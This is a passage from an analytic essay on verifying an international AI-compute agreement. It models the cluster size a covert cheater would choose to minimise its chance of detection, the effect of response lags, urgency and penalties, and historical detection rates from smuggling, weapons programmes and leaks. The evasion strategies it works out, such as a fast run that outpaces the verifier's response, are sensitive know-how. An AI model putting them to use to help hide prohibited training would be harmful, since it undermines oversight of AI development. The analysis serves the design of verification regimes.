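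Suppose N_v is 10,000 chips and the hazard rate below it is 0.1 per year. A run of 10^27 FLOP just under the threshold takes 7.9 years and has a 55% chance of detection. The table shows how high the hazard rate above the threshold would have to be for the largest cluster to have the same chance of detection. The AI Futures Project's estimate of secret Chinese diversion would imply a range of 20,000 to 280,000 chips for today's stock, and the table uses both ends of that range. A million is Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound.

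| Largest available cluster | Run length | Hazard rate needed above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.0 years | 0.2 per year |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 1 per year |
| 280,000 | 3.4 months | 2.8 per year |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 10 per year |

At a detection rate of 10 per year, the verifier would find a site in five weeks on average. That is hard to achieve even for a very large site, because satellites have to photograph it, analysts have to notice it, and investigators have to confirm what it is.

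The one-off risk makes the requirement much easier to meet. With the earlier risk of 3 × 10^−6 per chip, buying a million chips carries a 95% chance of detection before training begins, so a cheater who crosses the threshold would choose a smaller cluster than that. If the hazard rate above the threshold is h_high, the best size there is

N = √(K × h_high / g),

and its cumulative hazard is 2 × √(K × h_high × g). Just below the threshold, H is now 0.82, including the purchase. The two are equal at an h_high of about 0.71 per year and a cluster of about 137,000 chips. Anything above 0.71 keeps the cheater below the threshold, even if it could get a million chips. Purchase records and satellites therefore support each other here, since the risk of buying a huge cluster stops the cheater from simply outrunning the satellites.

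The model also assumes that the cheater knows the threshold, which even the verifier can only place between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. A cheater who left a margin and used 5,000 chips would need 15.8 years, and its chance of detection at the same background rate would rise from 55% to 79%. At 3,200 chips it would be 92%. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, leaving a margin adds little risk, because 5,000 chips finish in about two months and the chance of detection is under 2%.

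In practice, the hazard probably rises steeply around the threshold rather than jumping all at once. The elasticity rule then explains why there are two candidate sizes. On a small cluster, E is below 1 because most of the risk is background. E rises above 1 as sites start to become visible, and the size at which it crosses 1 is a local best. Once nearly every site is visible, more chips add little to the hazard, so E can fall below 1 again and the chance of detection starts to decline. The elasticity alone doesn't show which of the two low points is lower, so a cheater has to compare them.

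### When more chips save less time

The formulas so far assume that T = K/N. If the length of the project is instead proportional to N^(−γ), then H is proportional to h(N) × N^(−γ), and the same steps as before give

d ln H / d ln N = E(N) − γ.

The best size is now where the elasticity equals γ. For the power-law hazard, this means

N* = [γ × h0 / (k(α−γ))]^(1/α),

provided that α is greater than γ. If α is γ or less, the largest available cluster is still safest.

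The table uses the hazard rates from the worked example and the range of γ that the AI Futures Project's estimate implies for a research programme.

| γ | Best size, α = 2 | Best size, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | largest available |
| 0.90 | 28,600 | 90,000 |
| 0.78 | 25,300 | 35,500 |
| 0.54 | 19,200 | 11,700 |

When α is 2, the change is modest. When α is 1, the advantage of a very large cluster disappears if γ is even slightly below 1, and the best size can differ by a factor of eight within a plausible range of γ. This is because the curve for an α of 1 is almost flat at large sizes, so a small loss of efficiency is enough to reverse its slope.

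Calculating the chance of detection also requires knowing how long the project would take at some cluster size. If it takes 9.5 months on 100,000 chips and γ is 0.78, a cheater facing an α of 2 would minimise the chance of detection by using 25,300 chips for 2.3 years, which would give a 32% chance of being caught. On 100,000 chips the chance would still be 58%. Going below the best size also raises the chance of detection less than before, with a 41% chance on 10,000 chips compared with 58% when γ is 1. Using a small cluster therefore adds less risk for a secret research programme than for a single training run, as long as the programme has enough chips to do the research at all.

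For a single run, γ changes with cluster size. In Meta's tests, roughly tripling the cluster to 100,000 chips multiplied the speed by 1.4 with the older restart method and by about 2.6 with the newer one. With an α of 0.5 and the hazard rates from the example, the same increase multiplies the hazard rate by 1.65. The cumulative hazard would rise by 18% under the older method and fall by 36% under the newer one. Whether using more chips lowers a cheater's chance of detection can therefore depend on how well its engineers handle hardware failures.

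The same reasoning limits when the most worrying result in the worked example applies, the 23% chance of detection for a million chips with an α of 0.5. Once a run's batches are far above the critical size, γ falls towards zero and eventually drops below any given positive elasticity. Beyond that point, extra chips raise the chance of detection, even if each one adds very little. A run of 10^24 FLOP reaches that point with a much smaller cluster than a run of 10^27 FLOP.

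### A cheater who does not know the hazard

So far we have assumed that the cheater knows the hazard curve exactly. A real cheater would have to guess how well satellites, customs officers and intelligence agencies work, and a wrong guess can make detection much more likely. Suppose it thinks an α of 2 and an α of 0.5 are equally likely, with the other numbers as in the worked example. Its chance of detection at any size is then the average of the two columns.

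That average is 77% at 10,000 chips, 60% at 31,600 and 58% at 100,000. It rises to 65% at 300,000 and then falls to 61% at a million. The lowest value in this range is about 57%, near 60,000 chips. That size would be a poor choice if the cheater knew α was 0.5 and a mediocre one if it knew α was 2.

If the cheater could learn the true exponent before choosing a cluster size, it would use 31,600 chips in one case and a million in the other, and its average chance of detection would be about 31%. Not knowing how the verifier's methods depend on cluster size raises that chance to 57%, even though the methods are no better.

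## How response time, urgency and penalties change the choice

After a verifier detects a secret training run, it has to confirm what it has found, governments have to decide what to do, and somebody has to cut the power, seize the chips or destroy the site. The time this takes is the *response lag*, R. A cheater who finishes training before the response can copy the model elsewhere, and the response comes too late.

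### When detection comes too late

To stop a run, the verifier has to detect it at least R before the end. The cheater therefore needs to stay hidden for only T − R years, and completes the run with probability

exp(−h(T − R)).

If the whole run is shorter than R, the verifier cannot stop it, however good its sensors are.

A response lag favours larger clusters. Without a lag, more chips help the cheater as long as the elasticity E is below 1. With one, they help as long as

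E(N) < T / (T − R).

The right-hand side is always above 1. It becomes very large as T approaches R, because shortening the run slightly then removes most of the time in which a detection would matter.

The table applies a three-month lag to the earlier example of a 10^27 FLOP run with an α of 2. It leaves out the risk from purchases for now.

| Cluster size | Run length | Chance of detection during the run | Chance that the verifier stops it |
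|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 58% | 57% |
| 36,000 | 2.2 years | 40% | 36% |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 58% | 45% |
| 152,000 | 6.3 months | 72% | 48% |
| 250,000 | 3.8 months | 87% | 35% |
| 317,000 | 3 months | 92% | 0% |

The cheater now has two good options. One is a slow run on about 36,000 chips, where the cumulative hazard that counts is about 0.45. The other is a fast run on 317,000 chips or more, which ends before anyone can act. Most sizes in between are worse than both, and 152,000 chips is the worst.

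The verifier detects 92% of the fast runs but stops none of them. An agency that judged itself by its detection rate would therefore rate its performance highest on the runs it could not prevent.

The cluster size needed to outrun the verifier is K/R, which depends heavily on the compute ceiling.

| Response lag | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 317,000 | 3,200 | 320 |
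| 1 month | 950,000 | 9,500 | 950 |
| 1 week | 4.1 million | 41,000 | 4,100 |
| 1 day | 29 million | 289,000 | 28,900 |

These figures assume that large clusters lose no efficiency. If chips did useful work only 80% of the time, as in Meta's tests with 100,000 GPUs, finishing a 10^27 FLOP run within a three-month lag would take about 396,000 chips. At the two lower ceilings, the clusters are small enough that such losses hardly matter. A verifier has little chance of interrupting a run at those ceilings, so it has to find the chips before training starts.

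The verifier is more likely to stop the fast run if the response time is unpredictable. Suppose the lag is equally likely to be one month or five, so that it still averages three. The chance of stopping the fast run, which uses 317,000 chips, rises from zero to 41%, while the chance of stopping the slow run stays at 36%.

### What rules out the fast run

A fast run needs many chips, and buying them is risky. With the earlier one-off risk of 3 × 10^−6 per chip, a cheater buying 317,000 chips has a 61% chance of being detected before training begins. We assume that detection at this stage leaves the verifier enough time to act, which is reasonable if the site takes months to build. The best slow run now uses about 28,900 chips and has a 42% chance of failure, so the cheater would prefer it. The two options would be equally risky if buying 100,000 chips carried about a 15% chance of detection.

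A limited supply of chips can have the same effect. Ignoring purchase risk again, the fast run beats the slow one only above about 245,000 chips. The earlier estimate of secret Chinese diversion runs up to 280,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Both ranges extend past 245,000, so the supply of chips does not reliably rule out a fast run at a three-month lag. With a one-month lag, even 500,000 chips would leave the cheater with an 85% chance of failure.

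This protection weakens as the world makes more chips. In discussing its 2029 scenario, in which the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents, the AI Futures Project assumes a hidden cluster of about 500,000. A comment on its list of research questions cites a median estimate of 1.5 million, which the AI Futures Project says does not yet take detection into account. A cluster of 1.5 million could finish 10^27 FLOP in 19 days.

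A research programme is harder to rush. In the same scenario, a secret project works for more than ten years because it has far less compute than the legal companies. A three-month lag makes almost no difference to a project that long.

### A model that loses value while it trains

A cheater may also be in a hurry. Rivals may catch up, or the agreement may collapse and leave everyone free to train. Suppose that the value of the finished model falls at a continuous rate r per year of delay. Without a response lag, its expected value is

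V × exp(−rT) × exp(−hT) = V × exp(−(h + r)T),

where V is what the model would be worth today. The rate r enters the formula in the same way as the background hazard, so the best cluster size is

N* = [(h0 + r) / (k(α−1))]^(1/α).

With an r of 0.5 per year, the model loses 39% of its value in a year, and the best cluster size rises from about 31,600 chips to 77,500. The run takes a year instead of two and a half, but the chance of detection rises from 39% to 51%. The cheater accepts the extra risk because the larger cluster preserves 29% of the model's original value on average, compared with 17% for the smaller one. If the model's value fell by a factor of three each year, the rate at which algorithms have been improving, the best size would be about 110,000 chips and the chance of detection would be 61%.

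An agreement that works well reduces this urgency. When no rival is advancing, a cheater has time for a slow run that is harder to detect, so a verifier should then search more closely for small clusters. When the agreement seems likely to collapse, a cheater is more likely to use a larger cluster.

Urgency can also make the fast run the better choice again. With the three-month lag, the one-off risk and an r of 0.5, the best slow option is a cluster of about 84,000 chips, which keeps 28% of the model's value on average. The fast run on 317,000 chips keeps 34%, despite the higher risk of detection while buying them. Cutting the lag to one month would remove this option, because the cheater would need 950,000 chips and would have a 94% chance of being detected while buying them.

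### When a penalty deters

So far the cheater has lost nothing by failing except the model. Suppose instead that success brings a gain V and detection a loss L, such as sanctions or the destruction of data centres, and set the lag and urgency aside. Cheating pays only if

V × exp(−H) − L × (1 − exp(−H)) > 0.

Adding L to both sides gives (V + L) × exp(−H) > L, and therefore

H < ln(1 + V/L).

The lowest H in the example is 0.50, so a loss of more than about 1.5 times the gain deters even a cheater who picks the best cluster size. Smaller runs are much harder to deter. With the one-off risk included, the loss would have to be about 32 times the gain for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about 100 times for one of 10^24. A smaller model presumably brings a smaller gain, but the gain would have to be far smaller for the same penalties to deter the cheater.

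A heavier penalty does not change the best cluster size for a patient cheater, because the same size always gives the lowest H. But it can lead an impatient cheater to use a smaller cluster and train more slowly, even when the penalty is too weak to deter cheating. With an r of 0.5, a loss worth a quarter of the gain reduces the best size from 77,500 chips to about 67,000.

Punishment can also deter a run that is too fast to stop. A cheater using 317,000 chips finishes the model but has a 92% chance of being detected by then, so a penalty of about 1.1 times the gain would make the expected loss exceed the gain. This assumes that other states can still impose the penalty once the cheater has the model, which is doubtful if the model gives the cheater a large military advantage.

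The inequality assumes that a state loses nothing by obeying the agreement. A state that expects its rival to cheat may disagree. If it thinks it would lose half of V by staying honest, the penalty needed to deter it in the example rises from 1.5 to 2.8 times the gain. Penalties therefore work best when each state also trusts the verifier to catch the other.

### Cheaters who misjudge the risk or stop early

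Deterrence depends on the risk that the cheater believes it faces. Suppose it thinks the size-dependent hazard for 100,000 chips is 0.1 per year when the true figure is 1. It will choose 100,000 chips, expecting a 15% chance of detection when the actual chance is 58%. At the risk it expects, only a loss of more than 5.8 times the gain would deter it, so a penalty of three times the gain fails, though it would be ample if the cheater knew the true risk. If the cheater instead thinks the hazard is 10 per year, a loss of about a quarter of the gain is enough to deter it.

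A verifier therefore has a reason to show that its methods work. But a cheater who is unsure of the hazard curve tends to choose badly, so the verifier does best if cheaters know that detection is likely but don't know which cluster sizes are safest.

A project that has already started is harder to deter than one that hasn't, because only the remaining hazard affects the decision to continue. If the loss from being caught is three times the gain from succeeding, cheating is worthwhile only if H is below 0.29. At a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, a cheater would not start a run of two and a half years, but would continue one with less than 17 months left. Raising penalties partway through a run may therefore be too late to stop it.

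A cheater may also get a warning, for example when inspectors start asking about a particular site, and shut the project down before anyone can prove a violation. If the cheater escapes punishment this way in half the cases where the verifier would have caught it, the loss needed to deter it doubles to about three times the gain. The verifier has still kept the model from being finished, at least until the cheater resumes training from its last saved copy.

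### The "dry tinder" dispute

A verifier that takes time to respond may have the most trouble with chips it already knows about. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, and the deal slows algorithmic progress while the world's stock of monitored chips keeps growing.

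The two countries enforce the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". Almost all American data centres are in Mongolia, within China's reach, and almost all Chinese ones are in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar idea, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

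In July 2026 Tom Davidson objected, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, that the growing stock of chips would make a breakdown of the deal far more dangerous. Compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase speeds up an intelligence explosion about five times, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Whoever broke the deal could also use all the dangerous algorithms that companies had published but agreed not to run.

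T is measured in days, so even a few days' lag could exceed it. Davidson doubts that each step of the response would be fast enough. A cheater might compromise the monitoring equipment, disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, or send troops to defend its data centres. It could also copy its models and methods elsewhere before losing the hardware.

The speeds are uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold change in compute alters the speed by a factor of 3.5 to 8. A year's work would then take 6 to 30 days after the first hundredfold increase in compute, and between two hours and two and a half days after the second, though the second range applies an estimate for one tenfold change to four in a row. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that some steps take a fixed time, such as waiting a week for the result of an experiment. If such waits made up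 only 5% of a year's work, the work would take at least 18 days. That makes the one-day figure hard to believe, but a verifier would still have to detect the violation and respond within a few weeks.

Davidson's greatest worry is that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks, but here it would discourage the punishment, because a state that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own. Stopping the cheater from rebuilding would also mean destroying its chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of its economy. China would have another reason to hesitate, because destroying both countries' monitored chips would cut its compute from about half of the American total to a tenth.

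In the deterrence formula, this doubt greatly raises the loss needed to deter a cheater. If a state acts on only half of the violations it detects, that loss rises in the example from 1.5 times the gain to about four times. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but one false alarm could then lead to the destruction of much of the world's computing power.

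The AI Futures Project had anticipated the problem. Mutually assured compute destruction is part of its answer, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In the project's follow-up to the scenario, Thomas Larsen accepts that a version of Plan A could address the objection by limiting compute instead of algorithms, and adds that this version would be easier to enforce. Davidson leans towards a similar alternative, in which governments stop building chips and let software improve slowly. They could add hardware later if they needed it, whereas few would agree to destroy a huge existing stock.

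The project prefers more compute because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects. A hidden cluster of 100,000 GPUs gives a state little advantage when legal companies have vastly more, but under a complete halt that state might be years ahead of everyone. Growth in the legal stock of chips thus lowers V for a cheater with a hidden cluster, but shortens T for one that seizes monitored chips.

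The choice between the two depends mainly on how quickly and reliably governments would act, which nobody has tested. The AI Futures Project has not abandoned Plan A. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they would use to put Plan A or a full halt in place.

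### Would governments carry out the threat?

MIRI is more confident that they would. Its draft agreement begins with diplomacy and sanctions and allows states to go as far as destroying AI infrastructure. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which stops a project from succeeding, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens penalties severe enough to discourage the attempt. The delay before states respond weakens denial much more than punishment.

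MIRI expects that if leaders believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they would treat a secret project as a threat to their survival and risk war to stop it. They would also demand that other states prove they had stopped dangerous work, and a state that could not do so would face an attack on its data centres. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint". It could shorten the lag considerably, because the verifier would no longer need to prove a violation before acting, but it would also make mistakes far more harmful.

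Fear of being caught might also discourage a cheater. In the discussion of Plan A on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that countries serious enough to dismantle their own chip industry would not want a secret project, and guessed that spies would have a more than 70% chance of uncovering one. If that guess were right and governments always acted on the discovery, a loss of less than half the gain from cheating would be enough to deter it.

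Another reader disagreed, arguing that greater fear leads governments to set a lower limit but does not remove the temptation to exceed it, because each country still gains an advantage from AI slightly more powerful than the agreement allows. The first reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. Relying on fear is also difficult because the state most likely to cheat is the one whose leaders are least afraid.

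A third objection is that some cheating is too minor to provoke a war. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that serious people advocated a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but it never happened. The commenter expects violations to be quiet, deniable interference that stays below the threshold for retaliation. If so, a small violator expects a much lower penalty than the one written in the agreement, and L in the formula should be that expected penalty.

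Deterrence also needs a target with something to lose. A reader of MIRI's argument asked how an agreement would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which has money, is hard to defeat and would never sign. MIRI conceded that the problem is "non-trivial", but replied that its agreement would leave few spare chips for sale, because owners could keep using them under monitoring, and that governments would crack down on smuggling and on the small number of experts who might defect. This reply relies on denial rather than deterrence, and it works only if the verifier can keep the chips out of the cartel's hands.

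## What evidence there is on real detection rates

No agreement is in force, so there are no violations to study. Any values for the background hazard h0, the constant k and the exponent α therefore have to come from forecasts, chip smuggling, and secret weapons programmes that eventually became known.

### The Plan A estimates

The most detailed AI-specific estimates come from *Covert AI Projects*, a supplement that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2040* in July 2026. It estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI compute without unambiguous evidence reaching the United States, a range quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*. In the 2029 scenario, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 1.5 million.

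The hidden stock of chips cannot easily grow after the deal because, as Astral Codex Ten explains, auditors in the chip factories would make sure every new chip went to a licensed data centre. Most of the purchase risk therefore falls before the agreement starts.

The interval also gives an idea of how the one-off risk G grows with the number of chips. If there is a 10% chance that China could divert no more than 200,000 chips unnoticed, then China has about a 10% chance of being detected if it diverts 200,000. The same reasoning applies to the median and the upper end.

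| Chips diverted in 2029 | Chance of unambiguous evidence | One-off risk G | G per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 10% | 0.11 | 5 × 10^−7 |
| 1,500,000 | 50% | 0.69 | 5 × 10^−7 |
| 2,800,000 | 90% | 2.3 | 8 × 10^−7 |

On this reading, G rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips up to the median and faster after that, with an average exponent of about 1.2 over the whole range. G describes the risk of diverting chips, not how the yearly hazard of running them depends on cluster size.

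The examples in earlier sections used an invented risk of 3 × 10^−6 per chip, about five times the estimate for 2029. But today's stock of chips is a tenth of the 2029 stock. If exposure depends on the share of the world's chips that goes missing, the risk per chip today would be 5 to 8 × 10^−6, and the invented figure falls between the estimates for today and 2029.

A cheater would need about 317,000 chips to finish a 10^27 FLOP run within the verifier's three-month response lag. Diverting that many would carry roughly a 15% chance of exposure in 2029, compared with more than 90% today.

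The estimate also assumes that governments have far better records than outsiders, since the correction for Oracle's chips in Epoch AI's public count was more than three times the top of the Plan A range.

The AI Futures Project has described the chance of detection after the deal only in words. It expects to be very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists, thanks to better lie detectors and monitoring technology. Even without those, it thinks other states would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, though it is less sure of this. If "very likely" means 90% over the 11 years from 2029, the average hazard rate is 0.21 per year, and if it means 80%, the rate is 0.15. The reader who gave spies a more than 70% chance of uncovering a secret project set no time limit, but a 70% chance over the same period gives a rate of 0.11 per year.

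The AI Futures Project says that many of its team had different intuitions about covert projects during the writing and that it still has "substantial uncertainty". When asked about a world that had dismantled its chip industry, where a hidden cluster of 100,000 GPUs might matter more, it replied that its models did not make the outcome obvious either way.

One reader asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use, and noted that 1.5 million H100-equivalents is a lot of computing power compared with a human brain. If such a project could succeed in two years instead of ten, the verifier's chance of catching it would fall from 86% to 33%, assuming a hazard rate of 0.2 per year. The AI Futures Project worries more about covert projects if the deal comes late, when AI systems are already speeding up research.

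The other objection helps the verifier. A reader understood that most GPUs break within about five years, which would badly hurt a project that could not get new ones. Published failure rates do not settle the matter, but a cheater who had to keep replacing chips would face the risk of purchases throughout the run. (The "dry tinder" objection from Forethought concerns chips that the verifier already monitors, so it leaves these estimates as they were.)

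### What smuggled chips show

Chip smuggling offers the closest thing to a track record of detection for AI hardware. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China rests partly on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion is discovered.

An exposure rate of 25% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.29, and the full range of 10 to 80% corresponds to hazards of 0.11 to 1.6. These rates aren't an independent check on the Plan A estimates, because they come partly from tax evasion and corporate fraud.

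The record is more useful for showing how exposure happens than for estimating detection rates. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The research, for C4ADS, a group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers, without satellites or informants. It covers purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a company, already under US scrutiny, that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

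Some buyers hardly hide their use of restricted chips. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai whose developers named the chips in their permit applications. Bloomberg estimated that the sites would need more than 14,000 servers. Buyers have little reason to hide a breach of American law at home if their own government doesn't object, but a state breaking a treaty would have every reason to hide it. The ease of finding these sites is therefore weak evidence of how easily a verifier would find a secret one.

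A third kind of evidence comes from the finished models. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) examined published model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The lab recovered traces of the values the weights had before training, then looked for the hardware that would reproduce those values. Six models that four Chinese companies had released since April matched Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched an older generation. The lab confirmed two of the six matches on physical Blackwell chips.

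Unemployment Labs notes that the fingerprint identifies the hardware that created the weights, which suggests but does not prove that the same hardware trained the model. The larger difficulty for a verifier is that the method requires the weights. It could help confirm a violation if a copy leaked, but it does not raise the hazard rate while a state keeps the weights secret.

None of these investigations gives a detection rate per year, because nobody knows how many schemes they missed or when each one began. Secret weapons programmes have a longer history, and the dates of several are reasonably clear.

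### Four secret weapons programmes

In about 2000, Iran began building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium, with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. An Iranian opposition group publicly named the site in August 2002, and independent analysts later identified it in satellite images. Iran started a second, much smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow in about 2006. The American, French and British leaders made it public in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA that it existed.

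Syria began building a nuclear reactor at Al Kibar in about 2001, apparently with North Korean help. American analysts had spotted the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. Photographs from inside showed that it was a reactor, and Israel bombed the site in September 2007.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme in 1973, a year after it signed the treaty banning them. The programme employed at least 30,000 people at dozens of sites. An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979 and made Western governments suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

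| Programme | Size | Years hidden | Main means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | room for about 50,000 centrifuges | about 2 | opposition group, then satellite images |
| Fordow | room for about 3,000 centrifuges | about 3 | Western intelligence agencies |
| Al Kibar | one reactor | about 6 | satellite images, then photographs from inside |
| Soviet biological weapons | at least 30,000 staff | about 16 | defector |

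These programmes stayed hidden for about 27 years in total and ended in four discoveries. If they all faced the same constant hazard of discovery, the best estimate of it is 4/27, or 0.15 per year. With only four events, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.04 to 0.32. The three nuclear sites alone give 0.27 per year, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.66.

At a detection rate of 0.15 per year, a run of two and a half years has a 31% chance of detection and a run of 29 days has a 1% chance. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the data, since none of the four programmes was discovered in its first month and none could have finished its work by then.

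The starting dates are also debatable. Iran had worked on centrifuges in secret since 1985, in laboratories and workshops. If that work and Natanz count as one programme, it stayed secret for 17 years instead of two, and the overall estimate of the detection rate falls to about 0.1 per year. The small workshops escaped notice for many years while the large plant was discovered after about two, which suggests that size affects the chance of detection.

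Natanz and Fordow offer the only fair comparison between sites of different sizes, since both were enrichment plants in the same country within the same decade. Natanz had room for about 17 times as many centrifuges and came to light in two-thirds of the time. A hazard 1.5 times as high for 17 times the size implies an exponent of

ln(1.5) / ln(17) ≈ 0.14.

With one discovery at each site, the 95% interval for that exponent runs from about −1.2 to 1.4. Other differences between the sites also confound the comparison. Fordow was inside a mountain, which should have made it harder to find, but Iran was under close watch by 2006, which should have made it easier.

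Including the Soviet programme would make the exponent negative, because the largest programme stayed hidden the longest. Its long concealment had more to do with its circumstances than its size. The Soviet Union was a closed country, commercial satellite images did not exist for most of the period, and a biological weapons laboratory looks much like one that makes vaccines.

How the programmes came to light may be more informative than when they did. Insiders exposed the Soviet programme, and inside information was crucial at Al Kibar and probably at Natanz. Satellite images helped to confirm what insiders had revealed or, at Al Kibar, raised a question that the images alone could not resolve. If the same holds for data centres, much of the risk of detection would come from people who know about the project, and their number grows slowly with the number of chips.

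### Grimes's model of leaks

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to measure how often insiders talk in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which appeared in PLoS ONE in 2016. Grimes wanted to know whether a conspiracy as large as a faked Moon landing could stay secret. In the model, each of N people has a small, independent chance p of exposing the secret in any year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and Grimes uses this as the hazard rate. The probability of exposure within t years is then

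L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), after about six years. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, lasted about 25 years after a cure became available. The third was flawed forensic work at the FBI, which a scientist there exposed after about six years. Grimes assumed that each secret had a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for p.

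The same idea gives rough figures for two secret weapons programmes. The Soviet biological programme had one decisive defector in about 480,000 person-years (30,000 people for 16 years), or 2 × 10^−6 per person per year. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. At least four of its staff spied for the Soviet Union over roughly three years, or about 10^−5 per person per year. That figure is a minimum, because the project had fewer staff for most of its existence.

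The last two columns of the table show each rate multiplied by 500 and by 5,000 staff, which are reasonable sizes for a small and a large secret project given the earlier figures for AI companies.

| Case | People | Years | Leaks per person per year | Hazard for 500 staff | Hazard for 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 × 10^−6 | 0.002 per year | 0.02 per year |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 × 10^−6 | 0.002 per year | 0.02 per year |
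| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.5 × 10^−4 | 0.12 per year | 1.2 per year |
| Soviet biological weapons | 30,000 | 16 | 2 × 10^−6 | 0.001 per year | 0.01 per year |
| Manhattan Project | 129,000 | 3 | 10^−5 | 0.005 per year | 0.05 per year |

Over a two-and-a-half-year run, the PRISM rate gives a 0.5% chance of a leak with 500 staff and 5% with 5,000. The FBI rate gives 26% and 95% for the same staff sizes. Grimes used the lowest of the three original rates for the main results so that any error would favor the conspirators.

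The formula mistakenly treats the chance of a leak within a year as a hazard rate, so the hazard can never exceed 1 per year, however many people know the secret. If leaks are independent, the rate should be very close to N × p, which the table uses. For the 411,000 people Grimes assigned to the Moon landing, the original formula gives 3.7 years to a 95% chance of exposure, and the corrected rate gives 1.8 years. For 500 staff, the difference is small at every rate in the table.

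Critics found a second error in the cases where conspirators gradually die off. The published curves show the probability of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes issued a correction the same year. The error does not affect his leak rates, which he estimated assuming a constant number of people.

The choice of N matters much more. Grimes counted the NSA's whole workforce of about 30,000, although only a fraction of them can have known about PRISM. If 3,000 knew, the rate is ten times higher. The count of 6,700 for Tuskegee is also generous. The doctors there published results in medical journals, so outsiders could have objected decades earlier, but a leak exposes something only if somebody pays attention to it.

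Most of Grimes's insiders also lived in a democracy with a free press. An employee of a secret project in an authoritarian state would risk much more by speaking out and might have no journalist to call. But rival intelligence agencies would be trying to recruit that employee, whereas nobody was trying to recruit insiders from the Tuskegee study. The Manhattan Project shows that detection depends heavily on who is looking. Soviet agents reached several of its scientists, while Germany and Japan learned very little.

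Even the assumption that leaks are independent is doubtful. Colleagues share grievances and security officers, and a state can restrict what each person knows. A project with ten times the staff may therefore have less than ten times the risk. Even if leaks are proportional to staff, under the staffing figures invented earlier, going from 10,000 to 100,000 chips would multiply the risk from insiders by only 1.8, which means the risk grows with chip count at an average exponent of 0.26.

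### What the known cases leave out

Every estimate so far comes from secrets that somebody exposed. If 100 programmes started in the same year, each with a hazard rate of exposure of 0.05 per year, about 63 would be exposed within 20 years, after staying hidden for an average of 8.4 years. A historian who knew only those cases would estimate the hazard rate at 1/8.4, or 0.12 per year, more than twice the true value.

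Correcting for this requires guessing about programmes that nobody has found. The four historical cases give an estimated detection rate of 0.15 per year. Adding one programme that stayed hidden for 20 years would lower the estimate to 0.09, and adding three would lower it to 0.05.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president revealed them in 1993, although other governments had long suspected the programme. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The list of discoveries therefore depends partly on what states choose to admit.

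Selection also distorts estimates of α. If large programmes are easier to find, they are overrepresented in the historical record, and most small ones never enter it. The small ones that do appear are those that somebody happened to find, often quickly, so small programmes look easier to detect than they are. This shrinks the apparent difference between large and small programmes and makes the estimate of α too low. The small exponent from Natanz and Fordow may result from this bias.

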